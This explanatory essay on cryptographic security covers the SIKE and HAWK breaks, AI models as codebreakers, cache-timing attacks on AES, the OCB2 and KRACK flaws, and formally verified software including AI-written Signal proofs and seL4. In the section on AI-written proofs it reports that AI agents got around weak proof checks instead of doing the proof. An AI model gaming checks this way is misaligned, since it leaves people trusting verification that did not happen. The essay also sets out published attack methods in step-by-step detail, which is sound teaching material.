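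MD5, published in 1992, has a 128-bit digest, so finding a collision should take about 2^64 attempts. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its inner function, but with a starting value that MD5 does not use. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in MD5 itself, and the Flame malware, discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature. For SHA-1, designed by the NSA and published in 1995, finding a collision should take 2^80 attempts. Wang's team described a theoretical attack in 2005 that would take 2^69, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest after about 2^63 computations.

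SHA-2, which the NSA also designed, has remained unbroken since 2001. In 2024 researchers found an actual collision for SHA-256, its main version, but only for a version reduced to 31 of its 64 steps.

MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 all mix exclusive-or, addition and bit rotation, but they feed in the message differently. MD5 uses each of sixteen message words four times, unchanged. SHA-1 expands the sixteen words into eighty by exclusive-or and rotation, so an attacker can calculate exactly how a difference between two messages will spread. SHA-256 also uses addition in this step, so whether a difference spreads can depend on the carries. Aumasson points out that the SHA-1 attacks used differences that survived with exceptionally high probability. The designers of AES ruled out this weakness with their four-round theorem.

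### SIKE

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, entered the post-quantum competition in 2017 and is based on an idea from 2011. It uses elliptic curves, which are sets of points that satisfy a certain kind of equation and can be added together by a fixed rule. The secret is a long chain of maps, called isogenies, from a public starting curve to another curve. The public key specifies the final curve. Nobody knows a fast way to find the chain from the two curves alone.

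But for the two parties to arrive at the same secret, each one's public key must also include where its chain sends certain fixed points. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that this extra information could be used to break some variants of the scheme, but his method did not work against SIKE.

The attack that broke SIKE used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Two elliptic curves can be glued into a two-dimensional surface, and Kani's theorem determines when a map from such a surface leads to one that splits back into two curves. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru realised that SIKE's published points gave an attacker what was needed to apply the theorem. The attacker guesses one link of the secret chain, builds the corresponding surface and checks whether it splits, which it does if the guess is right and almost never otherwise. SIKE's smallest version in 2022 had a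 chain of 137 links with three choices at each, so a few hundred tests replaced a search through about 3^137 chains.

The attack on SIKE took about ten minutes on a single processor core, and a later version broke a larger parameter set in 11 seconds. NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round only a few weeks before. The attacker needs only the public key, so this is a clear case of a system failing within its stated threat model.

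### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme built on lattices, which are regular grids of points. A basis is a set of vectors whose whole-number combinations reach every point of the grid. HAWK's secret key is a basis, B, and its public key, Q, gives only the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them.

In two dimensions, for example, (1, 2) and (1, 3) form a basis of the ordinary square grid. Their squared lengths are 5 and 10, and their dot product is 7. An attacker who sees these three numbers must find whole-number vectors that produce them. That takes moments in two dimensions, but HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions. The attacker can forge signatures with any basis that produces the same numbers, not just the original.

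HAWK keeps its keys small by packing these numbers into a two-by-two matrix whose entries are polynomials in a symbol ζ, with ζⁿ = −1 and n = 512 for HAWK-512. This compact form has symmetries, and researchers had long known that one of them, replacing ζ with 1/ζ, could help an attacker. HAWK's parameters avoided the attacks based on this symmetry.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then warned in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that HAWK would lose half its bits of security if an attacker knew a nontrivial automorphism of its lattice, because key recovery would reduce to a problem of half the size. An automorphism is a symmetry that maps a lattice onto itself without changing any lengths. Van Gent and Pulles note that the HAWK team had already revised one of its assumptions after other researchers found an unexpected automorphism in 2024. But nobody knew how to find one that led to the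 key.

Claude Mythos Preview found a way, which Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, published in July 2026. It uses a different symmetry, written τ, which replaces ζ with −ζ and so reverses the sign of every odd power. Let

V = B⁻¹ τ(B)

The attacker doesn't know B, but can still work out what V must satisfy. Applying τ twice changes nothing, so

V τ(V) = B⁻¹ τ(B) · τ(B)⁻¹ B = I

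and τ(V) is therefore the inverse of V. HAWK requires B to have determinant 1, so V has determinant 1 as well. To invert a two-by-two matrix of that kind, one swaps the two diagonal entries and changes the sign of the other two. The condition on V therefore becomes a set of linear equations. A second set, with coefficients that anyone can compute from Q, ties V to the public key. The whole-number solutions of both sets form a new lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.

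A known algorithm finds those shortest vectors by solving problems of about half the new lattice's dimension. Combining V with τ then gives the automorphism that van Gent and Pulles had asked for, and their method recovers a working key. The cost of the hardest step grows exponentially with its dimension, so the smaller lattice makes a large difference:

| Version | Dimension of hardest step | Rough cost of one such step | Whole attack, in logic gates |
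|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge) | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | no total given |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

Anthropic announced that the expected work for a full key recovery against HAWK-256 had fallen from 2^64 to 2^38. In the paper, however, 2^38 is roughly the work for a single step, so it is not comparable to the 2^108 for HAWK-512, which covers the whole attack.

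HAWK-256 exists only as a target for attackers. Straznickas and Weis recovered the keys behind two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on one 96-core server, so anyone can check the result by running the code. Attacks on the full-size versions remain impractical, but HAWK-512 now falls far short of NIST's minimum security level, which corresponds to about 2^143 gates. Users could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but they would lose the compactness that made HAWK attractive.

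The search took about 60 hours, and its human operator was not an expert in lattices. One AI agent rejected the central idea as infeasible, and a second worked out how to make it work. HAWK had been the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates in the third round of NIST's contest for additional signatures, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records that HAWK left the contest on 29 July, one day after the announcement.

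Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, claim a much stronger attack, which requires computation that grows only polynomially with the key size. The attack depends on four unproven assumptions about numbers. If they hold, larger keys would not make HAWK secure.

### AI models as codebreakers

HAWK was a single target, and the people who reported the success chose it. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models more systematically, on 191 schemes taken mostly from four NIST competitions. Three of the researchers work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models in the main comparison.

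Attackers had already broken 49 of the schemes in practice. The researchers found no published practical attack on most of the other 142, so they also tested weakened versions at three levels of difficulty. The model gets a scheme's source code and plays a security game against a separate program that holds the secrets and answers only the queries the game permits. The model must submit a script, which the researchers run again on fresh secrets. In games where a guess is right half the time, the script must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which blind guessing achieves about once in 800 attempts.

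The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of two attempts, with two hours for each.

| Model | Known practical break | Weakened, easy | Weakened, hard | No known practical break, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
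| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

The first column partly measures memory, since the models may have read about those attacks. In the last column, the models together broke fourteen full-strength schemes, but only two of those had a flaw in the design. Of the other twelve attacks, ten used programming errors in the reference code and two used gaps in the written specification.

One of these was SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices. If both the message and its accompanying data are empty, SpoC-128 skips a scrambling step at the start. Two models independently found that two queries then reveal the whole internal state, and because the scrambling is reversible, an attacker can run it backwards to recover the key. The other was KINDI, whose designers left out a standard safeguard because of an incorrect proof that the scheme didn't need it.

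With sixteen hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 solved 47 of the 49 schemes with known breaks. It carried out the SIKE attack after 8.9 hours. But it spent most of the extra time finishing attacks it had already identified, and its additional successes against full-strength schemes again came mostly from programming errors. None of the models broke any version of AES except the weakened ones.

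### Does mathematical structure explain the difference?

Aumasson thinks that symmetric ciphers (where both sides share one key) and ordinary hash functions resist attack better because they have almost no mathematical structure. Exclusive-or and addition are both simple, but combining them spoils the patterns that would make either easy to analyse alone. After many rounds, an attacker has nothing simpler to study than the computation itself. He quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who calls such ciphers "very messy and robust" and compares designing one to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement.

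Public-key schemes can't be messy in this way, because the owner of the private key needs a shortcut that nobody else has, and that shortcut has to come from orderly mathematics. SIKE needed its extra points and HAWK needed its compact polynomials, and the attacks exploited those features. *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that HAWK's attackers used the added algebraic structure and did not affect the general lattice problem.

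Symmetric designs that do have algebraic structure provide a useful test. AIMer, a signature scheme that won South Korea's post-quantum competition, contains one called AIM2. In 2026 Alex Biryukov and colleagues recovered its secret from eleven outputs in about 33 hours, as Fluri and colleagues describe. The attack works only if someone misuses the scheme by repeating one secret with eleven different public settings. Aumasson himself gives the example of VSH, a hash function with a proof of collision resistance that failed at another basic task, hiding the input behind a given digest.

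AES is a harder case for this theory, because its S-box has a short algebraic formula. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk used the formula to write AES-128 as 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknowns, and proposed a way to solve them. Later analysis showed that their method does not work as claimed. The 2026 attack on seven rounds benefited from the formula, but only by removing one guess from an existing attack. Evidently a cipher can still be secure with a little structure in one component, if the other steps break up the pattern before it covers the whole cipher.

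Avoiding algebraic structure does not make a scheme secure, either. MD5 and SHA-1 had no elegant algebra, and differential attacks broke both. About a third of the AES candidates, all symmetric, were broken in the first year. Many of the 49 broken schemes in CryptanalysisBench are also symmetric, and several have flaws as simple as a tag that does not record the message's length. Some structured schemes have also survived. NIST has standardised Kyber and Dilithium, which are built on structured lattices, and neither has been broken. Structure seems to matter most after a scheme has survived the obvious attacks. Attacks on symmetric designs then tend to advance one round at a time, whereas a single theorem led to a complete break of SIKE, which had appeared sound, in one summer.

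### Could anyone have picked the survivors?

According to Bernstein's lists, 48 post-quantum submissions to NIST were unbroken after the first round. NIST advanced 28 of them, and attackers had broken ten of those by the end of 2023, along with two of the twenty it left behind. So more than a third of the schemes that passed a year of review and expert selection were later broken. The difference between the two groups doesn't show that NIST chose badly, because cryptographers spend more time on schemes that might become standards, and some of the twenty may be weak without anyone having looked.

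The experts were too pessimistic about SHA-2. After the attacks on SHA-1, NIST opened a competition for a replacement family in 2007, partly out of concern that SHA-2 would be broken next because its design was similar. The winner became SHA-3, but SHA-2 has not needed replacing.

Some failures were easier to predict. Simple arithmetic was enough to foresee the end of DES. Dobbertin's result gave users of MD5 eight years' warning, and users of SHA-1 had twelve years between the first theoretical break and the first collision. For SIKE and HAWK, the warnings identified the part of the scheme at risk but not the attack. Petit had shown that SIKE's extra points were dangerous, and NIST had asked in its report on HAWK's second round for more study of the problem that the attack later exploited, in the same number system.

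Time under public attack was a better guide to a scheme's security than selection by experts. Of the post-quantum submissions, 30% fell in the first thirteen months, but only about 5 or 6% of the survivors fell each year after that, on average. A cautious buyer in 2001 could have noted that AES had been through three years of public attack, that the best shortcut attack worked only on versions with substantially fewer rounds, and that a theorem covered the most dangerous known method. SIKE had been reviewed for even longer when it fell, but it had no equivalent of AES's extra rounds, so no one could have watched a partial attack progress.

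## Cryptographic software: attacks around the cipher and proofs of the code

The mathematics of AES has held up, unlike that of SIKE and HAWK. But people use AES through a program that runs on a particular processor, inside a protocol that supplies the keys and cuts messages into blocks. The security game for AES does not cover the program, the processor or the protocol, and attackers have several times read data encrypted with AES without weakening the cipher.

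### How a processor's cache reveals an AES key

Fetching data from main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. It copies data in chunks called lines, typically of 64 bytes. A program can read data many times faster from the cache than from main memory.

In the early 2000s, fast AES software did not calculate SubBytes and MixColumns afresh for every block. It looked up their combined result in four tables, each with 256 entries of four bytes. In the first round, the program combines a message byte p with a key byte k and uses the result as a position in one of the tables:

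position = p ⊕ k

Lookup time depends on whether the part of the table being read is in the cache, so timings carry information about the lookup's position. An attacker who knows p and learns the position can compute the key byte, because k = p ⊕ position.

Daniel J. Bernstein turned this into a working attack in *Cache-timing attacks on AES* (2005). Other work on a server repeatedly pushes certain lines of the tables out of the cache, so messages that need those entries take slightly longer on average. Bernstein first measured this pattern on a copy of the server with a key he knew. Suppose encryption on the copy is slowest when the fourteenth message byte XORed (⊕) with the fourteenth key byte is 8. If the victim's server is slowest when the fourteenth message byte is 147, the fourteenth byte of its key is probably 147 ⊕ 8 = 155.

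Bernstein used roughly 200 million timings to recover a complete AES key from a server on another computer running the widely used OpenSSL library. He made the task easier by having the server report its own precise processing times. He argued that an attacker could average out the extra noise of a real network with more measurements, but he did not demonstrate that.

Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer needed far fewer measurements in *Cache Attacks and Countermeasures* (2006). Their attacker can run an ordinary program on the victim's machine, so the two programs share a cache. One of their methods works like this:

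1. The attacker's program reads enough of its own data to fill the cache.
2. It triggers the encryption of a known message. Each AES lookup brings a line of a table into the cache and pushes out some of the attacker's data.
3. It reads its own data again and times each read. A slow read means that AES used the table line that belongs in that part of the cache.

A 64-byte line holds sixteen entries, so the attacker learns only the first four bits of a position. If the message byte starts with 0011 and the lookup used line 1001, the key byte starts with 0011 ⊕ 1001 = 1010.

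A single encryption is not enough to identify the four key bits, because AES-128 makes 36 lookups in each table and touches most of its sixteen lines. The attacker therefore tests each guess against many encryptions. The correct guess always predicts a line that AES used, so a guess that predicts an unused line even once can be ruled out. A wrong guess does so in about 10% of encryptions, since the other 35 lookups all miss the predicted line with probability (15/16)^35 ≈ 0.10. If the measurements are clean, a wrong guess has only about a 0.4% chance of surviving 50 encryptions.

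This yields half of every key byte, or 64 of the 128 bits. The table positions in the second round depend on the other half, four key bytes at a time, so the attacker only has to test four groups of 2^16 combinations. Osvik, Shamir and Tromer recovered the full key used by Linux's disk encryption from 800 writes to the disk. The measurements took 65 milliseconds and the analysis took three seconds.

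The cache attacks are bypasses, because the security game does not let the attacker measure time. Paul Kocher had already named cache hits as a possible leak in 1996, in the paper that introduced timing attacks. NIST also considered timing when it chose AES, but its 2001 report wrongly listed table lookups among the operations that are not vulnerable, a claim anyone could have tested by measuring the software.

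### OCB2: a proof with an error

AES encrypts one block at a time. For longer messages, programs follow a procedure called a mode of operation, and many modes also add a tag, a short value that lets the receiver detect tampering. Cryptographers can often prove that a mode is secure if the cipher inside it is. Phillip Rogaway published a mode called OCB2 with such a proof in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. According to the proof, an attacker who could have messages of their choice encrypted still could not produce a new ciphertext that the receiver would accept.

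In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu produced one after a single encryption. Their attack is short enough to follow in full. OCB2 calculates a secret mask L from a nonce, which is a number that the sender uses only once. It multiplies L in a number system where addition is exclusive-or, so 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Let E be AES under the secret key and let ℓ be the code for "the last block has 128 bits". A two-block message M₁, M₂ becomes

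C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁)

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ ℓ)

The last block of a message always gets the second kind of treatment. If the message has only one block, the formulas are therefore

C₁ = M₁ ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ), with tag E(6L ⊕ M₁)

The attacker asks for the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is ℓ, and receives C₁ and C₂. The first equation now gives E(2L ⊕ ℓ) = C₁ ⊕ 2L. The attacker then sends the receiver a one-block ciphertext, C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with the same nonce and the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂. The receiver decrypts it to

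(C₁ ⊕ ℓ) ⊕ (C₁ ⊕ 2L) = 2L ⊕ ℓ

and calculates the tag that this message should have:

E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ ℓ) = E(4L ⊕ ℓ) = M₂ ⊕ C₂

This matches the attacker's tag, so the receiver accepts the forgery. The attacker never learns L or the key, and a stronger cipher would not have helped. Within weeks, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata extended the attack to read messages too.

OCB2 was broken within its stated threat model by an attack that used only what the proof allowed. Rogaway's proof relied on a general result that holds only if the two kinds of treatment never share a mask. Encrypting one message meets that condition, but the forged message uses 2L for a last block when the original had used it for a first block. The error went unnoticed for fourteen years, although the proof and the standard were both published. Proof-checking software would have rejected the step without a proof that the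 condition held, which was impossible because the condition was false.

### KRACK: a proof that stopped too early

The 2017 attack on Wi-Fi did not invalidate the relevant proof. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. After the third message, the phone installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero and sends the fourth. If the fourth message is lost, the access point sends the third again.

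Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens exploited this in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), which gave KRACK its name. Their attacker sits between the two devices and blocks the fourth message. When the repeated third message arrives, the phone has already started sending encrypted packets. It installs the same key again and resets the counter to zero.

WPA2's usual AES mode generates a stream of bits from the key and a counter, and combines that stream with the data by exclusive-or. When the counter restarts, the stream repeats. The eavesdropper then has two messages encrypted with the same bits, as the Venona codebreakers did with duplicate pad pages. The result was worse on some Android and Linux devices, where the software erased the key from memory after first installing it and so installed an all-zero key the second time.

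Changhua He and colleagues had published a proof of the handshake in 2005. Vanhoef and Piessens point out that their attack does not contradict it, since the key stays secret and both devices are talking to each other. The proof stopped at key agreement and did not model when or how often a device installs the key. The encryption mode had its own proof, which assumed that a counter value never repeats under one key. Nobody had proved that the handshake ensured this.

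Vendors fixed the problem by preventing devices from installing the same key twice. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a model that included the counters and key installation, and proved that the patched protocol resists this kind of attack. Researchers therefore needed a broader proof to address KRACK, whereas for the OCB2 attack they needed to check the existing proof more carefully.

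### Constant-time code and AES instructions

The standard defence against cache attacks is constant-time code, in which no secret value affects which branch the program takes, which memory address it reads, or how long an instruction runs. For AES, this means giving up the lookup tables. In 2009 Emilia Käsper and Peter Schwabe showed that a program can instead calculate the S-box with simple logic operations on many blocks at once and still run fast.

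A simpler solution came in 2010, when Intel began selling chips with instructions that carry out a whole AES round in hardware, without any table in memory. Most modern laptops and phones have such instructions, so the 2005 and 2006 attacks fail against programs that use them. Designers of operating-system kernels face the same kind of leak whenever two programs share a cache.

Constant-time code depends on a model of the processor, and that model can be wrong. The 2022 Hertzbleed attack exploited the way many processors change their clock speed with power consumption, which depends on the data. It extracted keys over a network from constant-time implementations of SIKE, a few weeks before a separate attack broke SIKE's mathematics.

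### Verified libraries

Programmers make mistakes in constant-time code as in any other, so some researchers let software do the checking. HACL\*, which Jean-Karim Zinzindohoué and colleagues presented in 2017, is a cryptographic library written in F\*, a language in which code and proofs go together. Its authors proved three properties of each algorithm:

- The code never reads or writes memory that it should not.
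- It always calculates the same result as a short mathematical specification.
- Its branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets.

HACL\* achieves the third property by giving secret numbers their own type, and the language provides no way to compare two of them or to use one as a table index. The type checker would therefore reject the table-based AES of the early 2000s before it ran. Mozilla put HACL\* code into Firefox in 2017.

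EverCrypt (2020) combined HACL\* with verified assembly code behind a single interface, including a version of AES that uses the processor's AES instructions. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) notes that EverCrypt's users still have to trust F\* itself and Z3, the automatic solver that completes most of the proof steps. HACL\* users normally trust a C compiler as well. Verified compilers exist, but testers have found bugs around those too.

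The rule about secret numbers has exposed at least one leak that people had missed. In late 2023, engineers at Cryspen, which develops the verified library libcrux, were writing a verified version of Kyber when they noticed that the reference code divided a secret number. On some processors, the time a division takes depends on the number being divided. Researchers later used divisions of this kind to recover Kyber keys from a Raspberry Pi computer.

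In November 2025 the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux's post-quantum signature code could produce different keys and signatures on different machines from the same input. The error was in a hand-written substitute for a single ARM processor instruction. The substitute was unverified because the proofs assumed the instruction's behaviour.

In early 2026 Nadim Kobeissi reported further defects in libcrux and a companion library, hpke-rs, in *Verification Theatre*. One was a message counter in hpke-rs that could overflow after about four billion messages and start repeating nonces, the same kind of failure as in KRACK. This counter also lay outside the verified code. Kobeissi objected mainly to how such libraries are advertised. A buyer who reads "formally verified" will probably assume that the label covers the whole library, when the proofs may cover only the arithmetic.

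### Flaws found by AI models

Unverified libraries have many more known faults, and AI models are quickly finding others. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries before it found its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES. The library flaws were all mistakes in implementing sound algorithms. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project fixed twelve flaws, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. In the most serious, OpenSSL copied a nonce from an incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking the nonce's length. A proof of memory safety, like the one for HACL\*, would have ruled this out.

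Such proofs used to take specialists years, which is the main reason so little software has them. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, which takes a statement of what a library's public functions should do and writes the internal specifications and proofs. It produced a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library, and the first proof of a popular implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. It did not change the code that runs. The work took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99, although people had supplied a trusted collection of mathematical facts to start from.

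An AI model can write a convincing but false proof, so its proofs need an independent check. Proof assistants such as Lean suit this task because a small program, the kernel, checks every step. The checking still needs care. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes earlier experiments in which AI agents got around weak checks instead of doing the proof. It also notes that in Microsoft's effort to verify its SymCrypt library with AI-written proofs, some steps rely on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

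### The Signal proof

The largest proof of this kind so far concerns libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that Google DeepMind used to prove security properties of libsignal.

The proofs cover the protocol's PQXDH handshake, in which two people agree on a secret even if one of them is offline, and its Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys during the conversation. The guarantees include handshake secrecy and authentication, so each side knows whom it is talking to. They also include forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if a key leaks later, and post-compromise security, which restores protection after an attacker has had temporary access to a device.

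The DeepMind team proved these properties of the compiled program, the instructions that an ARM processor executes, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. The team needed a formal description of what each ARM instruction does. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents also drafted that description. An error in it could undermine all the proofs that use it.

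The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Roughly 1.2 million cover the reasoning about the protocol, and 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the machine instructions. The summary attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives the total as "over three million", but the length of a proof matters little once Lean has checked it. Readers still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor.

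No earlier document defined security for libsignal in a form that Lean could use, so people and AI models wrote the specifications together. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), citing DeepMind's account, reports that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents also checked the finished work and flagged about 1% of it for a second human review. The project took four weeks, with a head start from specialists who had already verified smaller parts of Signal. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Cryspen had analysed PQXDH with Signal since 2023 and later worked on the new ratchet from the start of its design.

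A specification can be so weak that even faulty code satisfies it. To test for this, the team reintroduced two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long ago, into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents stopped too soon. But the team knew both bugs in advance, so the test is weaker evidence about kinds of bug that nobody has seen yet.

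### What the Signal proof assumes

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, by the website VPNLab, lists what the proof leaves out. The team compiled one version of libsignal, 0.105.4, for Linux. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the binary was a small test program for one-to-one conversations that did not contain the whole library. The proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, accounts used on several devices, or WhatsApp's own software, although several headlines suggested that it covered WhatsApp.

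Three other exclusions correspond to failures that have already happened elsewhere:

| Left out of the proof, or assumed | An earlier failure of this kind |
|---|---|
| Side channels such as timing | The cache attacks on AES |
| Generation of keys | Duplicate pad pages in Venona |
| Correctness of some low-level cryptographic code | The faulty ARM substitute in libcrux |

The last of these is easy to overlook in a proof that goes down to machine code. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* explains that the researchers assumed some cryptographic functions were secure without checking their code. If one of those functions gave wrong results on a certain processor, the theorems would still be valid but would not describe what happened on that machine.

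The proof revealed no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered. Together with the earlier analyses, this makes a serious design flaw in one-to-one messaging considerably less likely. The proofs have been public only since 10 November 2026, so this is not yet a case of a threat model holding against skilled attackers. Anyone can now search the 26,000 trusted lines for a missing condition like the one in OCB2, or for an event the model leaves out, as the Wi-Fi proof left out key installation.

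That search may be the hardest part to automate. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. The proofs may also still be expensive. Google did the work free of charge as research and declined to disclose the cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). In April 2026, Signal and two partner organisations launched Signal Shot, a separate public project that aims to verify the protocol and the complete app.

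## seL4: an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode. It decides which program runs next, which memory each program can use and which programs can communicate. Because the hardware gives the kernel access to everything, no other software can defend itself against a faulty kernel. For example, an attacker who controls the kernel can copy the keys out of an encryption library's memory, even if the library has been verified.

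Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4* (2026), Gernot Heiser applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of bugs. A microkernel is much smaller because it keeps only the functions that need privileged mode and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. The microkernel seL4, which Heiser helped create in Sydney, has 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

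Small size helps, but the same rule still predicts ten or more bugs in a kernel of that length, and attackers need only one. The commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities. The seL4 team therefore set out to prove that its kernel had no bugs of this kind, and finished the first proof on 29 July 2009.

### Capabilities and a forbidden write

In seL4, a program can use an object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a token that identifies one object and lists what its holder may do with that object. The kernel keeps each program's capabilities in its own memory and programs refer to them by slot number, so a program cannot forge a capability by writing bits to memory it controls.

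Suppose a car's computer runs a music player and a brake controller. An attacker has taken over the music player and wants to overwrite the brake controller's memory.

The attacker first tries an ordinary write instruction. The processor's memory management unit (MMU) looks up every address in page tables, which record the memory each program can access. The music player's page tables have no entry for the brake controller's memory, so the MMU stops the write and hands control to the kernel. The kernel suspends the music player and reports the fault to whichever program handles its errors.

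The attacker now needs a new page-table entry, and only the kernel can create one. So the music player asks the kernel to map a block of memory, and names slot 12 of its capability table. The kernel finds nothing in slot 12, returns an error and changes nothing. Trying the other slots doesn't help, because they contain only the capabilities somebody gave the music player. Even a read-only capability for the brake controller's memory wouldn't help, because the kernel would create a read-only entry and the MMU would still stop the write.

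A cleverer attacker might try to edit the page tables. In seL4, programs receive free memory as "untyped" and ask the kernel to turn it into a specific object, such as a page table or a block for ordinary data. If the music player could use the same memory as both, it could write its own page-table entries. The kernel does not reuse memory while an object occupies it, and the team proved that no two objects ever overlap.

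### From specification to machine code

In their 2010 account of the project, Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, which chooses the next thread (a running strand of a program), is a good example:

- The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread that is ready to run, or to do nothing.
- The executable specification tells it to search a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and take the first thread that is ready.
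- The C code does the same with arrays, pointers and tightly packed bits.

The proof shows that each level refines the one above it, which means that it never does anything the level above does not allow. Let s be a state of the detailed version, σ a state of the abstract version, and R(s, σ) the statement that the two correspond. For every possible step, the team had to prove:

if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed version can move from s to s′, then the abstract version can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds

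If this is true for every step, it is true for any number of steps. The team proved it once between the abstract and executable specifications and once between the executable specification and the C code. Together the two proofs link the C code to the abstract specification.

The steps in the model include those taken by ordinary programs, which can change anything they have access to in any way. The proof therefore covers every possible malicious program, just as Shannon's proof for the one-time pad covers every eavesdropper.

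Tests can run every part of a program and still miss an error. Klein and colleagues give the example of code that computes x/y if x is less than y, and y/x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run both branches without error, but the code divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1. The seL4 proof rules out such errors for all inputs, along with buffer overflows, null-pointer errors, endless loops inside the kernel and code injection.

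In 2010 users still had to trust the compiler, which turns C into machine code. The team later built tools that compare the compiled kernel with the C code and prove that the two behave alike. Where this check is available, a compiler bug cannot go undetected.

### What the proof cost and what it found

The kernel that Klein and colleagues verified had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers about 7,500 lines of the C and excludes the rest, which start the machine up. It is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into reusable tools and libraries. Designing, writing and testing the kernel took about two and a half person-years.

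Matching the C code to the executable specification uncovered 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The earlier stage, which matched the two specifications to each other, led to about 500 changes. About half of them related to design mistakes, such as a missing check on user-supplied input.

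The proof also has to be maintained as the kernel changes. One new system call took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and repairing it took about one person-year. Heiser puts the current proof at well over a million lines. He notes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a specification a thousand times longer would take about a million times the work. This is the main reason nobody has verified Linux this way. The AI-written Signal proof suggests that labour may become less of an obstacle.

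### The integrity and confidentiality theorems

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows something it shouldn't. The team therefore proved further theorems about the specification, and these carry over to the C code. The proofs start from a policy that defines which components may read from, write to or send messages to which others.

Under the integrity theorem, the kernel changes a memory location while acting for a component only if the policy allows that component to change it. In the example, no request from the music player can change the brake controller's memory.

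Confidentiality is harder to state, because nobody can tell whether a secret has leaked by looking at one run of the system. The theorem compares two. Write s ~ t if the music player cannot tell state s from state t. If no one is allowed to send it information, then

s ~ t implies s′ ~ t′

where s′ and t′ are the states after the system has run for a while from each starting point. Two systems that differ only in the brake controller's secrets therefore look the same to the music player at the start and at every later point. If the policy does allow someone to send it information, the two starting states must also agree on what the sender knows.

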